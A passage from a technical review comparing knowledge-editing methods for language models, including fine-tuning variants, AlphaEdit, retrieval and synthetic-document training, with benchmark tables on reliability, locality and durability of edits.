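| LoRA | 93.4 | 9.1 | 18.7 | 71.0 |
| LocFT-BF | 99.1 | 69.5 | 25.2 | 75.5 |
| AlphaEdit | 86.7 | 70.1 | 48.1 | 45.5 |
| UltraEdit | 61.9 | 20.0 | 22.7 | 73.0 |
| CrispEdit | 99.1 | 80.5 | 57.4 | 76.0 |
| CrispEdit-Seq | 98.3 | 71.1 | 72.8 | 74.0 |

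Ordinary fine-tuning, LocFT-BF and CrispEdit are tied under teacher forcing, but their scores span 34 points in free generation. CrispEdit's projection accounts for most of the difference between it and ordinary fine-tuning. With a sample of only 100 texts, the projection raised reliability from 46.8 to 74.2 and GSM8K from 50 to 75.

CrispEdit took about four minutes to make the 3,000 edits, not counting the time to compute the curvature, while AlphaEdit took more than seven hours.

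CrispEdit-Seq handles edits that arrive in groups, which held 100 edits each in this test. After each group, it adds the curvature of the new edits to the running matrices, so later training avoids the directions that earlier edits use. It doesn't need to store the edits themselves. Its reliability was 71.1, close to AlphaEdit's 70.1, and it avoided AlphaEdit's loss in mathematics. Unprotected sequential fine-tuning scored 3.6. This is good evidence that fine-tuning can process a stream of edits without revisiting old ones, provided something else protects the old edits.

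LocFT-BF's score of 69.5 is well below the 99.0 in its own paper, although the models wrote freely in both tests. The missing end marker is a plausible reason. The score drops to 25.2 without the instruction, and FT-M showed the same pattern in the *Mirage* tests. Some of the fine-tuned models in the CrispEdit paper also repeated fragments of their answers many times. If the missing marker is the reason, a small change to the training data would remove part of CrispEdit's lead over LocFT-BF.

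The tuning also favored CrispEdit. Ikram and colleagues chose its cutoff separately for each dataset but kept the EasyEdit library's settings for the baselines. On ZsRE, other cutoffs gave CrispEdit reliability scores between 37.8 and 80.3.

The advantage was less consistent on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. CrispEdit scored 62.9 on WikiBigEdit with the instruction, compared with 76.8 for LocFT-BF. After the ZsRE edits, its score for following instructions fell from 48.3 to 32.8.

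With 10,000 ZsRE edits to Llama-3-8B, CrispEdit's reliability was still 77.4, while LocFT-BF's fell to 53.5 and AlphaEdit's to 0.3. Ikram and colleagues suggest that a single layer is too small for so many edits. But Yang and colleagues stored 100,000 edits in one matrix with almost perfect reliability, including in free generation, so differences in training seem a better explanation than a limit on capacity.

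### Two locality scores for the same method

CrispEdit was designed to protect performance on general text, and it does less to protect the facts nearest an edit. On CounterFact, its locality was 55.2, compared with 89.4 for the unedited model and 69.1 for AlphaEdit. The two edited models generalized almost equally well under teacher forcing, at 73.0 and 72.0. AlphaEdit preserved neighboring facts better but lost much more general ability, scoring 37.5 on GSM8K compared with CrispEdit's 76.5.

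These locality scores look much better than those for KLOD and the methods compared with it, mainly because Ikram and colleagues use CounterFact's ranking rule, while Jeong and colleagues check whether the top prediction is unchanged. Both groups made 3,000 CounterFact edits to Llama-3-8B.

| Method | Top prediction unchanged | Original answer ranked above the new one |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 100.0 | 89.4 |
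| AlphaEdit | 15.8 | 69.1 |
| UltraEdit | 6.4 | 51.4 |
| LocFT-BF | 1.9 | 44.6 |

The order is the same under both rules, and LocFT-BF comes last. The sizes of the scores give very different impressions.

Suppose a model used to answer "Ankara" when prompted for the location of the Turkish Historical Society's headquarters. After the edits, it gives "Istanbul" a probability of 30%, "Ankara" 20% and "Glasgow", the edit's new answer, 10%. The ranking rule counts the original fact as preserved because "Ankara" is still ahead of "Glasgow", even though the model now gives the wrong city. The rule misses any error that doesn't involve the edit's new answer, and most of the changes that Jeong and colleagues analyzed were of that kind.

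The ranking rule can also give a broken model a middling locality score, because choosing randomly between two answers scores about 50. In the tests by Ikram and colleagues, MEMIT destroyed the model, with reliability and GSM8K scores of 0, but its locality was still 49.4. LocFT-BF's locality was lower, at 44.6, which means that on average the edited model preferred an edit's false answer for neighboring subjects slightly more often than not.

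The agreement rule is too strict in a different way. If the model used to continue with "Ankara" and now continues with "the city of Ankara", the change in the first predicted token counts as damage. A score of 1.9 therefore doesn't mean the model has forgotten 98% of the neighboring facts.

Pletenev and colleagues avoided both problems by counting the reliable answers that a model lost entirely. A company updating a model with thousands of new chief executives could run an equivalent test by asking the edited model, in free generation, about chief executives who had not changed.

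## Whether updates reach whole documents and reasoning, and survive later training

A model that answers every direct question about the new chief executives may still fail to use those updates when a question depends on them indirectly. After the Apple edit, for example, answering "Who runs the company that makes the iPhone?" requires the model to get from the iPhone to Apple and from Apple to John Ternus, but the word "Apple" doesn't appear in the question. ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit attach the new answer to the key that middle layers produce at the last token of "Apple". If the model identifies the company at another token, or only in a layer after the edited ones, the edited layers don't produce that key and the model can give the old answer.

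Fine-tuning doesn't explicitly tie an edit to the subject's token, so it may avoid this problem. But it usually trains the model only to write "John Ternus" after certain prompts. That may not help when the name is a step toward another answer, such as where Apple's chief executive studied.

### Direct questions and multi-step questions

Gao, Kujanpää and colleagues measured the difference on Qwen3-32B, a model that can write out its reasoning before it answers (*Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories*, 2026). One of their datasets contains realistic changes, such as invented people becoming government officials or chief executives. Another, MQuAKE-CF, contains counterfactual statements such as "The official language of Japan is Swedish". For their fine-tuning baseline, they trained the model on the answers to several wordings of each direct question.

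In the table, the number before each slash is the model's accuracy when it answered immediately, and the number after is its accuracy when it reasoned step by step first.

| Method | Counterfactual, edited question | Counterfactual, multi-step | Realistic, multi-step |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 93.2 / 28.9 | 12.8 / 11.9 | 3.6 / 1.4 |
| AlphaEdit | 97.6 / 35.5 | 17.6 / 14.2 | 4.3 / 3.6 |
| Fine-tuning | 100 / 99.3 | 23.7 / 27.1 | 86.5 / 83.5 |
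| Multi-step training | 98.6 / 97.9 | 89.0 / 83.0 | 93.8 / 94.4 |

AlphaEdit's edits mostly failed on multi-step questions, and when the model reasoned before answering, it got even the edited question wrong about two times in three. This is a serious weakness for models that normally reason first. Implausible facts can cause some of these failures. In one case, an edited model generated the claim that Harry Kendall Thaw was married to Vishal Bhardwaj, labeled it fictional in its reasoning, and reverted to its earlier knowledge. But implausibility can't be the whole explanation, because AlphaEdit's accuracy on reworded questions also fell from 63.2 to 13.5 on the realistic changes.

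A counterfactual edit also conflicts with other facts the model has learned about its subject. *From Memorization to Absorption* (2026) avoids some of this conflict by rewriting whole wiki pages, consistently replacing their names, dates and other facts.

Fine-tuning did far better on the realistic changes than on the counterfactual ones, probably because of where the new fact comes in the chain of reasoning. A model knows little about an invented person, so most of the realistic questions probably have that person's name as their final answer, like the iPhone question. The MQuAKE-CF questions can depend on up to four edited facts, and the model may have to use a new answer as the starting point for the next step.

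AlphaEdit sometimes beats plain fine-tuning. On a third dataset, ReCoE, which asks for comparisons, counts and similar operations, AlphaEdit averaged 41.8 and fine-tuning 28.8 when the model answered at once. When the model reasoned step by step first, AlphaEdit averaged 18.7 and fine-tuning 30.4. Fine-tuning also did more damage to neighboring facts in MQuAKE-CF, where its locality was 52.7 when the model answered at once, compared with 76.1 for AlphaEdit and 96.5 for the unedited model.

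The last row of the table shows the method Gao and colleagues propose. For each edit, another language model writes a short background story. The model being edited then generates related facts from its existing knowledge and combines them with the new one to make questions. For example, if the new fact is that Robert Sterling has become chief executive of McDonald's, a question might be "What is the slogan of the company Robert Sterling leads?" One copy of the model answers with the story in its context, and a second copy, with a LoRA adapter, learns to match those answers, usually without the story.

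The type of training question matters more than the rest of this procedure. When Gao and colleagues trained on direct questions but kept the rest of the procedure, accuracy on the counterfactual multi-step questions fell from 89.0 to 36.0. The stories help too. When the first copy received a bare statement instead of a story, it sometimes wrote that it had to go along with the user's fact even though it conflicted with real-world knowledge, and the second copy learned to treat the fact as a temporary assumption.

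LocFT-BF, which reached 100,000 edits, normally trains on one bare question and answer per edit. Its near-perfect reliability is therefore weak evidence that the model can reason with those facts.

### From one answer to a whole paragraph

News usually arrives as text, and an operator may want the model to learn a paragraph without breaking it into triples. This is hard for MEMIT because the single value vector it uses for each edit would have to make the model generate the entire paragraph.

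AnyEdit avoids this problem by dividing the paragraph into segments of fixed length. It finds a value for each segment at the token just before the segment begins, then solves for one weight change that covers all of them. Another editor, UnKE, updates all the weights in one layer.

In *Is Fine-Tuning an Effective Solution?*, Xiong, Tan and Chen suspected that fine-tuning had done badly on such texts because of its settings. They varied which tokens counted toward the loss, how many layers and which matrices were trained, and whether they used a chat template, the fixed markers that an instruction-tuned model expects around a question and its reply. The best version, FT-UKE, uses the template and trains W_out in one layer, with the loss computed on every token of the target text.

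The researchers made 975 edits to Llama-3-8B one at a time, based on CounterFact records rewritten as longer texts. The scores below are ROUGE-L, which measures how closely an output's wording matches a reference text. For locality, the reference is the unedited model's output. The last column shows the average when they made edits in batches of 100.

| Method | Edited question | Reworded question | Locality | Average | Average, batches of 100 |
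|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 24.6 | 14.2 | 59.3 | 32.7 | – |
| UnKE | 98.0 | 34.1 | 43.3 | 58.5 | 47.2 |
| AnyEdit | 100.0 | 43.3 | 43.3 | 62.2 | 38.2 |
| AdaLoRA, best settings | 100.0 | 75.2 | 36.6 | 70.6 | 22.1 |
| FT-UKE | 100.0 | 65.5 | 48.5 | 71.3 | 61.6 |

FT-UKE's lead over the best specialized editor grew from 9 points to 14 as the batch size increased from 1 to 100, although its own scores fell to 49.2 on reworded questions and 35.9 on locality. The study didn't test larger batches or edits that accumulate in one model, so the growing lead is encouraging but doesn't establish that FT-UKE would stay ahead with thousands of documents. On UnKEBench, another set of long texts, FT-UKE had lower locality than AnyEdit (50.0 versus 60.2).

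The settings had large effects. Computing the loss on only the final token lowered the average from 71.3 to 21.6, and training W_out in every layer gave 17.9. Adding the chat template raised AdaLoRA's average from 56.3 to 70.6. Xiong and colleagues report an even larger gain for FT-UKE, but their row for FT-UKE without the template looks like a copying error, because all eight numbers are identical to AlphaEdit's results for a different model and dataset.

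*AnyEdit++* (Tian, He and colleagues, 2026) improves AnyEdit by choosing better places to divide the text. Fixed-length segments can cut a phrase in half, as in "6 is the product of" followed by "2 and 3". AnyEdit++ starts new segments at the tokens to which the model assigns the lowest probability (the highest −log p), where a new idea often begins. The keys at these boundaries are less alike, so the weight changes for different segments interfere less.

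Tian and colleagues also tried these boundaries with FT-UKE. The scores below use BLEU, another measure of matching wording, and are averages over seven kinds of text, including mathematics, code and news.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 40.4 | 62.4 |
| AnyEdit | 72.6 | 81.8 |
| AnyEdit++ | 75.0 | 85.3 |
| FT-UKE | 99.9 | 99.5 |
| FT-UKE with the new boundaries | 99.95 | 99.6 |

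The new boundaries made almost no difference to FT-UKE, which was already reproducing the texts nearly word for word. More importantly, ordinary gradient descent on one matrix beat the improved specialized editor by 14 to 25 points.

However, a model that can recite a text may still fail to use the facts in it. For example, it could reproduce an article about Apple's new chief executive perfectly and still answer the iPhone question with Tim Cook's name.

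### Training on thousands of documents about one fact

An important fact appears in many different texts in a model's original training data. Synthetic document fine-tuning imitates this. A language model generates thousands of news articles, textbook passages and other documents in which the new fact is true, and the model being edited continues training on them.

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) compared this method with AlphaEdit and with putting the fact in the prompt. They used 24 false facts, ranging from plausible news, such as a golfer turning down a new league, to the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. For each fact, they trained a separate LoRA adapter for Llama-3.3-70B on 40,000 generated documents and 40,000 ordinary web pages.

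They tested how deeply the new fact had taken hold, which they call belief depth, in three ways:

- Generality tests ask for something that depends on the fact. If the false fact is that cakes bake at 450°F, the model might have to write software for an oven or estimate a bakery's maintenance costs.
- Robustness tests put pressure on the answer. The prompt may warn the model that its recent training included something false, or another model may argue against the fact for four turns.
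- Probes are simple classifiers trained on the model's internal vectors to separate true statements from false ones. They test whether the new fact looks like a true statement inside the model.

The document-trained models usually passed the generality and robustness tests, except on the most absurd facts. Prompting did well on generality but often failed under pressure. AlphaEdit did poorly throughout, and adding edits that reworded each claim didn't consistently help.

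Reasoning for longer before answering barely affected the document-trained models. In a stricter test on one smaller model, with 20 false and 20 true facts, a probe could not distinguish the most plausible false facts from true ones.

The comparison put AlphaEdit at a disadvantage because it is designed for short triples. Slocum and colleagues had to break each several-paragraph description into single sentences with a subject and an object, and they found it difficult to keep enough context in each one. Their appendix describes the edited matrix as the up-projection, although AlphaEdit normally changes the down-projection. This may be an error in the description.

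Training on paraphrases of one description worked about as well as training on varied documents when the test asked direct questions, but much worse when it covered indirect consequences. A benchmark that scores only the edited question and its rewordings could easily fail to detect the advantage of varied documents.

The amount of generated text also matters. *SPA* (2026), a study of continued pretraining on such text, reports only 58.2% accuracy on questions about 200 Wikipedia passages with five generated samples per passage. Accuracy improved with 27 samples per passage, and the study tested up to 3,200.

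Apart from the probe test, every model that Slocum and colleagues trained held one new fact, far short of thousands of updates. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) also reports on 25 models that each learned one fact from 10,000 documents. These models resisted pushback in conversation better than models that received the fact in the prompt, even when the prompted models had been trained to accept such facts.

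Cost is the obvious obstacle. Slocum and colleagues paid between $16 and $80, depending on the model, to generate 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, or 20 million tokens in total. The next table extends those figures to 3,000 facts and also includes the smallest number of documents that typically had an effect in their tests, about 2,000 per fact.

| Documents per fact | Training text for 3,000 facts | Cost of generating it |
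|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 3 billion tokens | $2,400 to $12,000 |
| 40,000 | 60 billion tokens | $48,000 to $240,000 |

A company could manage the lower figure for important changes, but it makes little sense for every Wikidata revision. Real news may need fewer documents than false facts, since it doesn't usually contradict basic knowledge and genuine articles about it already exist.

The method can make a model mention the subject of its training documents where it doesn't belong, which ordinary locality tests could miss. After training on documents about the drug Relyvrio, a model mentioned the drug in its advice on choosing a career in healthcare policy. Mixing web pages into the training data reduced such mentions, as did starting each generated document with a special tag and leaving the tag out of the loss, which taught the model to associate the subject with the tag. The problem might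 shrink with thousands of subjects in the training data, because no single one would dominate.

### What later training does to edits

Operators often fine-tune a model for a particular task after updating its facts. Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, edited several models with MEMIT, AlphaEdit or MEND and then trained them on unrelated commonsense questions. These are the reliability scores for GPT-J on ZsRE:

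| Editor | Edits | Before later training | After LoRA | After full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 100 | 99.1 | 88.8 | 98.0 |
| MEMIT | 1,000 | 99.1 | 84.5 | 98.7 |
| MEMIT | 10,000 | 96.6 | 66.5 | 89.4 |
| AlphaEdit | 100 | 99.3 | 84.7 | 98.5 |
| AlphaEdit | 1,000 | 99.3 | 84.7 | 99.0 |
| AlphaEdit | 10,000 | 89.8 | 50.0 | 74.6 |

After LoRA training, MEMIT kept about 90% of its score with 100 edits and 69% with 10,000, while AlphaEdit kept 85% and 56%. Cheng and colleagues report that after training with DoRA, a variant of LoRA, MEND's score fell from 68.3 to 49.8 with 1,000 edits and from 45.3 to 27.6 with 10,000.

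They also reported that, for AlphaEdit with 10,000 edits and LoRA, 25.3% of the edits that had worked before the later training failed after it. But the average score in the same test fell by almost 40 points, so the two figures can't both be right if they use the same scoring rule. The true survival rate is therefore uncertain, though both measures show a substantial loss.

The subject of later training affects whether edits survive. After 100 MEMIT edits, GPT-J scored 89.9 when Cheng and colleagues trained it with DoRA on commonsense questions, but 75.6 when they used HotpotQA, a set of questions that depend on factual knowledge. Edits tended to survive when the new answer was a common word, such as "English", and to disappear when it was a rare one, such as "Lecanorales". The original fact didn't always return. One edit had changed an artist's place of work from Paris to Philadelphia,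 and after further training the model answered "London".

Full fine-tuning damaged edits less than LoRA did on GPT-J but much more on Llama-2-7B, where AlphaEdit's ZsRE score fell from 93.2 to 24.4 with 1,000 edits. On CounterFact's ranking test, Llama-2 scored about 48 after full fine-tuning, whether it had received 100 edits or 10,000. That score is close to chance, which suggests that the training disrupted both old and new answers; a return to the old facts would have brought it near the unedited model's 20.

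Cheng and colleagues suggest that AlphaEdit's edits are fragile because it changes weights only along directions that existing knowledge hardly uses. Later training can change weights along those directions without raising its own loss, so nothing protects the edits.

This is plausible for LoRA because its matrix A starts from random values, so its weight changes can run along directions that the training text never uses. It is less plausible for full fine-tuning, because a plain gradient step changes a matrix only along the directions of the inputs it receives.

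Another possible cause is that later training changes the keys. In the earlier example with two weights, the edit had the key (0.8, 0.6). AlphaEdit would change the weights by (0, 1.667), and a gradient-style method would change them by (0.8, 0.6). Either change raises the output by 1. If later training of the lower layers shifts the key to (0.8, 0.4), AlphaEdit's change raises the output by only 0.67, while the gradient-style change raises it by 0.88. An edit that relies on a large weight in a little-used direction is more sensitive to small shifts in that direction.

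The evidence on which layers can be trained safely after editing is contradictory. In one experiment on Llama-2 with 1,000 AlphaEdit edits to CounterFact facts, reliability was 90.6 after training all layers, 57.8 after training only the edited layers, and 60.3 after training only the others. But in the same paper's main results for the same model, editor, dataset and number of edits, reliability was 52.4 after LoRA and 56.9 after DoRA. Compared with those figures, training fewer layers would make little difference.

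Cheng and colleagues did not test facts added by fine-tuning, so their results don't show whether such facts last longer. Fine-tuned facts are not permanent, since depth-first training and plain LoRA both lost earlier facts while adding later ones. But the later training in those cases taught more new facts, which may do more damage than training on commonsense questions. A direct comparison would put the same facts into two copies of a model, one with AlphaEdit and one with breadth-first fine-tuning, and give both copies the same unrelated training.

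An operator who controls the whole process can avoid much of the problem by training the model for its task first and updating the facts last. With LocFT-BF, repeating 3,000 edits after each round of task training would take about 14 minutes. This doesn't help a company that releases an updated model for its customers to fine-tune, because the customers would need the list of edits to repeat them.

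## What retrieval and dedicated editors still offer

Edits to a model's weights can fade under later training. A company can avoid this by keeping new facts outside the weights and using retrieval to add them to the prompt. The same store of facts works after any amount of fine-tuning, and on WikiBigEdit, models using retrieval answered direct questions far more accurately than models updated with LoRA.

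Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) argue in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* that the structure of a model's internal vectors makes changing its weights inherently risky.

### Directions in which activations barely vary

Ren and colleagues ran models on 100,000 text samples and collected the vectors that the MLP in each layer produced. In an 8-billion-weight Llama model, these vectors have 4,096 numbers each. A standard decomposition finds 4,096 perpendicular directions and gives each one a singular value σ_k, which measures how much the vectors vary along it. With n samples, the typical size of the signal in direction k is σ_k/√n. If an edit shifts a vector by c_k in that direction, the relative change is

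R_k = √n |c_k| / σ_k

In layer 20 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the largest singular value was 537.5 and the smallest was 0.00000716. The typical signals in those two directions were therefore about 1.7 and 0.00000002. A shift of 0.001 would be negligible in the first direction, with an R of 0.0006, but about 44,000 times the typical signal in the second.

The argument assumes that activations vary very unevenly across directions, that each edit is small enough for a linear approximation, and that the directions stay roughly fixed over a short series of edits. If successive edits also push the same way, R grows in proportion to the number of edits. Ren and colleagues found, however, that the weak directions drift quickly during sequential editing, which they expect to make the problem worse.

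The formula is correct, but it's almost true by definition, because dividing any shift by a tiny number gives a large one. It doesn't show that later layers use the weak directions. Ren and colleagues acknowledge this and look for a link to behavior by correlating R with reliability over a series of edits. The correlation was −0.96 for MEMIT and −0.86 for ROME, but only −0.20 for AlphaEdit. Distortion and damage both grow as edits accumulate, so a strong correlation doesn't show that one causes the other.

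Their measurements after a single edit fit the theory less well. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an AlphaEdit edit pushed R above 1 in nearly all of the 4,096 directions at every layer listed, while a MEND edit did so in at most 14. Yet MEND's reliability fell to zero within ten edits, while AlphaEdit's was still 69 after more than a thousand. ROME and MEMIT also produced almost identical average values of R at every layer listed, although ROME changes one layer and MEMIT changes several. The measure may therefore reflect something other than the edits. One possibility is rounding error, since the largest singular values are often more than ten million times the smallest, which is about the limit of 32-bit arithmetic.

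Ren and colleagues call their theory a falsifiable hypothesis and say that their findings are not a wholesale rejection of weight editing.

### Retrieval compared with editors and weak fine-tuning

Their experiments are more persuasive than the theory. The retrieval method, SCR (selective contextual reasoning), filters the stored facts closest to a question and adds only the relevant ones to the prompt. The models wrote their answers freely, and another language model judged them. These are the results for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a model that reasons before answering, after sequential edits from ZsRE:

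| Method | Reliability | Generalization | Locality | Portability | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 3.0 | 3.0 | 15.5 | 4.4 | 6.47 |
| SCR | 90.0 | 90.0 | 15.5 | 45.3 | 60.19 |
| AlphaEdit | 46.0 | 35.0 | 8.0 | 7.6 | 24.16 |
| GRACE | 38.0 | 3.0 | 15.5 | 4.0 | 15.13 |
| WISE | 2.0 | 2.0 | 7.5 | 2.5 | 3.50 |
| FT-L | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| AdaLoRA | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.00 |

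Locality here is accuracy on unrelated questions, so a perfect method that left those answers unchanged would average about 79. The reliability scores are whole numbers, which suggests that this test used only about 100 edits. With more than 1,000 edits on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, SCR averaged 55.60 and AlphaEdit averaged 35.48.

The two zeros for fine-tuning are weak evidence about fine-tuning in general. FT-L trains toward the wrong target, and AdaLoRA was trained depth-first here, although it needs breadth-first training to keep its edits. Ren and colleagues showed that retrieval beats AlphaEdit and badly configured fine-tuning, but they did not test LocFT-BF, KLOD or CrispEdit, so it is still unknown how retrieval compares with well-configured fine-tuning on the same edits.

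Testing the reasoning model revealed a weakness that a direct question might miss. One edit named Dagobert as the father of Eteocles. The edited model began its reasoning with "Dagobert?", then rejected that answer and settled on Clovis I. General collapse does not explain the error, because AlphaEdit had barely affected the model's mathematics, with the average score falling from 53.5 before editing to 53.1 after 100 edits.

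Ren and colleagues also gave edited models access to SCR's retrieval. After the full set of ZsRE edits, AlphaEdit with retrieval did worse than the unedited model with retrieval, scoring 81.9 against 84.4 on reliability and 26.8 against 46.4 on portability. The weight changes had made the model worse at using the facts in its prompt.

### What retrieval costs

SCR needs no time to make an edit, but with 1,000 facts in the store it took 1.75 seconds to answer a question, compared with 0.83 seconds for a model edited with AlphaEdit. AlphaEdit took 14.07 seconds per edit, so its faster answers would make up for the time spent on 1,000 edits after about 15,000 questions, which a busy service might receive in minutes. Fine-tuning shares this advantage because it also changes the weights. At LocFT-BF's 0.27 seconds per edit, faster answers would make up for the editing time after roughly 300 questions,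 though differences in hardware could change that figure.

Retrieval also has side effects. After sequential editing with SCR, the model's answers to unrelated questions exactly matched the unedited model's answers 46% of the time, compared with 1.3% for AlphaEdit. SCR did not reduce accuracy on these questions, so many of the changes were probably harmless differences in wording.

Even with the right fact in the prompt, a model may still give the answer it learned in training. *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (Jung, Lee and Lim, 2026) addresses both problems with a system called LightEdit. A small classifier decides whether each retrieved fact is relevant to the question. If none is, the unedited model answers. If one is, LightEdit adds it to the prompt and lowers the score of the old answer's first token, based on how likely the model is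 to give that answer without the new fact. After the Apple update, this would make "Tim" less likely as the first word of the reply.

On CounterFact, LightEdit scored 99.7 for reliability, 81.4 for generalization and 97.8 for locality, while AlphaEdit scored 71.4, 64.1 and 53.3. The fine-tuning baseline again scored very low on reliability, at 5.6. LightEdit's classifier needs training, though Jung and colleagues trained it on only a small sample, and using the method requires knowing which old answer to suppress.

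A store of facts needs maintenance too. *RAG or Learning?* (2026) points out that most retrieval methods assume a largely static collection and don't model how knowledge changes over time. A store that holds both the 2022 and the 2026 news about Apple needs dates, or a rule for deciding which entry is current.

Retrieval also does not solve the problem of using new facts. *MedKIT* (Thede, Atri and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 methods, including AlphaEdit, MEMIT, merged LoRA and three kinds of retrieval, on five models. The updates were 283 cancer-treatment findings published from 2025 onward, delivered in 48 weekly batches. A typical finding might be that one drug combination is inferior to another for colon cancer. Most methods taught the models to answer direct questions about the findings, even when reworded. Questions that reversed the order of the two treatments were harder, and no method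 meaningfully improved performance when the model had to reason with the finding in an open-ended comparison or recommend a treatment consistent with it.

### How deployed models get new facts

An assistant with a search tool works much like SCR, except that it retrieves facts from the web, so nobody has to enter each one. Developers can also train a new model on later text or continue training an existing one.

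In *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026) continued training six open models, with between one and eight billion weights, on educational web pages collected after each model's knowledge cutoff. They then tested the models on questions drawn from daily news. Five of the six models improved on events after the cutoff, and five improved on earlier events. Each model's average score on 13 general tests stayed within 0.01 of its starting value. A carefully filtered set of 6 billion tokens worked as well as a broader set of 40 billion, and LoRA matched full training when its rank was high enough.

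These results are also evidence against a broad reading of Ren and colleagues' theory. Their formula applies to any weight change, and training on billions of tokens changes the weights many thousands of times. If small shifts in weak directions were enough to ruin a model, continued training should have ruined these models.

Older knowledge probably survived because the web collections mixed old facts with new ones, as did the training sets that Gangadhar and Stratos built. Only 30–40% of the addresses in the collections were new, and the rest had already appeared in earlier collections.

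But continued training gives little control over individual facts. On multiple-choice questions about events after the cutoff, OLMo2-7B went from wrong to right on 11.8% and from right to wrong on 6.0%. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 5.2% and 2.1%. The overall gains were about as large on questions written from articles in the training set as on other news questions, so training on an article did not guarantee that a model would learn its facts. A company that needs a model to stop naming Tim Cook as Apple's chief executive can't rely on this method.

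It is harder to establish whether developers use specialized editors in their products. *Moir* (2026), which proposes a new editor, says that deployed models increasingly rely on editing to correct facts and remove content, but it offers this as motivation for the research and doesn't tie the claim to a particular product. The comparisons between editors and fine-tuning use open models in laboratory tests, so they don't show whether companies use editors.

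### The case for dedicated editors

*Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (2024) criticizes the field but defends its purpose. It argues that models in use should be able to learn new facts over time, and that people should be able to control individual beliefs in them. That is a good reason to want targeted updates, but dedicated editors need a further justification because fine-tuning can make targeted updates too.

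One possible justification is the single urgent correction. ROME outscored fine-tuning on single CounterFact edits in Gangadhar and Stratos's tests, but the results that Ren and colleagues report for single ZsRE edits are mixed:

| Model | Method | Reliability | Accuracy on unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | Unedited | 3.0 | 12.6 |
| Llama-2-13B | ROME | 57.4 | 5.6 |
| Llama-2-13B | AdaLoRA | 58.8 | 11.5 |
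| Llama-2-13B | SCR | 70.4 | 18.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | Unedited | 2.2 | 11.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | ROME | 68.5 | 6.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | AdaLoRA | 22.8 | 12.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | SCR | 49.3 | 11.6 |

ROME was clearly the most reliable of these methods on Qwen. However, SCR's reliability on the same model was 85.4 when its store held all the edits, and it's hard to see why finding a fact in a store of one should be harder. A single ROME edit also roughly halved accuracy on unrelated questions on both models. An operator who controls the prompt can add an urgent correction there immediately, so ROME is mainly useful for a model that has to run without retrieval or added instructions.

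Speed is a weaker argument for dedicated editors than it once was. *Moir* suggests that editing could absorb corrections "in minutes rather than months", but that compares editing with full retraining. LocFT-BF is far faster than AlphaEdit, and UltraEdit is much faster than LocFT-BF only when edits arrive in many small groups.

UltraEdit also doesn't need to keep past edits, but neither does CrispEdit-Seq, which is a form of fine-tuning. A list of edits takes up little space anyway, and keeping one lets the operator withdraw a mistaken edit or repeat the edits after later training.

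### Edits that switch on only when needed

Protecting neighboring facts is a better argument for special methods, since ordinary fine-tuning does this badly. Li, Xu and Xu (2026), in *ALOE*, store each edit as two vectors inside one MLP layer. An address vector v determines which inputs activate the edit, and a write vector u carries the new answer. The layer's output becomes

Wh + Σ g_i(h) u_i

Here h is the vector entering the matrix W, and g_i is a gate between 0 and 1 that depends on how closely the direction of h matches the address v_i. The gate is exactly zero when the match falls below a threshold. For a question about Nintendo, the gate for the Apple edit should stay closed, and the layer should behave as if that edit did not exist. GRACE and WISE also apply edits selectively, but ALOE needs no separate codebook or router.

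Li and colleagues set the addresses using rewordings that should open the gate and other prompts that should not. The hardest of those other prompts share the edit's subject but are about something else, such as Apple's headquarters. The researchers then adjust the addresses on text that the model generates. In one set of tests, removing this step lowered reliability by 55 points, and removing the calibration of the gates lowered locality by 96.5 points.

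Across three models with 839 to 1,301 edits, ALOE scored between 95.5 and 99.9 on reliability and between 98.1 and 100 on locality, measured as agreement with the unedited model's generated text. No other method tested did so well on both measures across all three models. But ALOE scored only 21.7 to 47.2 on generalization. AlphaEdit generalized much better with Llama-3.1-8B on ZsRE, scoring 90.1, but its locality was only 52.7. On a sample of CounterFact edits, ALOE's gate opened to an average of 0.86 for the original prompt and 0.06 for a rewording, so a user who asked about an edited fact in different words, such as "Who runs Apple these days?", would often get the old answer.

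The added vectors also take up space. In Llama-3.1-8B, W has 14,336 inputs and 4,096 outputs, so each edit adds 18,432 numbers. After about 3,200 edits, the additions would be larger than W, and 100,000 edits would add 1.8 billion numbers to a model of 8 billion. Li and colleagues fitted each set of edits all at once, so it's unclear how ALOE would handle a stream of news. They also did not include fine-tuning in the comparison, which leaves open how ALOE compares with KLOD.

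### Editing as an instrument

Editors can also help researchers study how models store facts. Researchers can change one layer to test a specific idea about what that layer does. For this use, an editor doesn't need to handle thousands of edits or outperform fine-tuning.

A successful edit alone is weak evidence of where a fact is stored, since almost any layer can learn a new answer. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) adds that an edit may work through an unknown shortcut instead of changing what the model represents. In its example, an edit changes Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue from French to English but fails when the prompt contains a negation. Experiments on storage therefore need checks such as negated prompts, as well as causal tracing or a similar method to show where the original answer comes from.

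### The case against

In the best-known critique, *Emptying the Ocean with a Spoon*, Pinter and Elhadad (2023) object to treating language models as editable stores of facts at all. Training teaches a model to continue text plausibly, so it may repeat a common mistake, and two runs of the same prompt can give contradictory answers. They argue that correcting facts one by one encourages people to trust models as sources of fact, which models were not built to be.

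Their title refers to scale. Wikidata had more than 107 million entries in October 2023, and facts change faster than anyone could correct them one by one. This part of the argument is now out of date, because computing time is no longer the obstacle. At LocFT-BF's speed, training once on all of WikiBigEdit, which covers roughly five months of Wikidata changes, would take about 38 hours.

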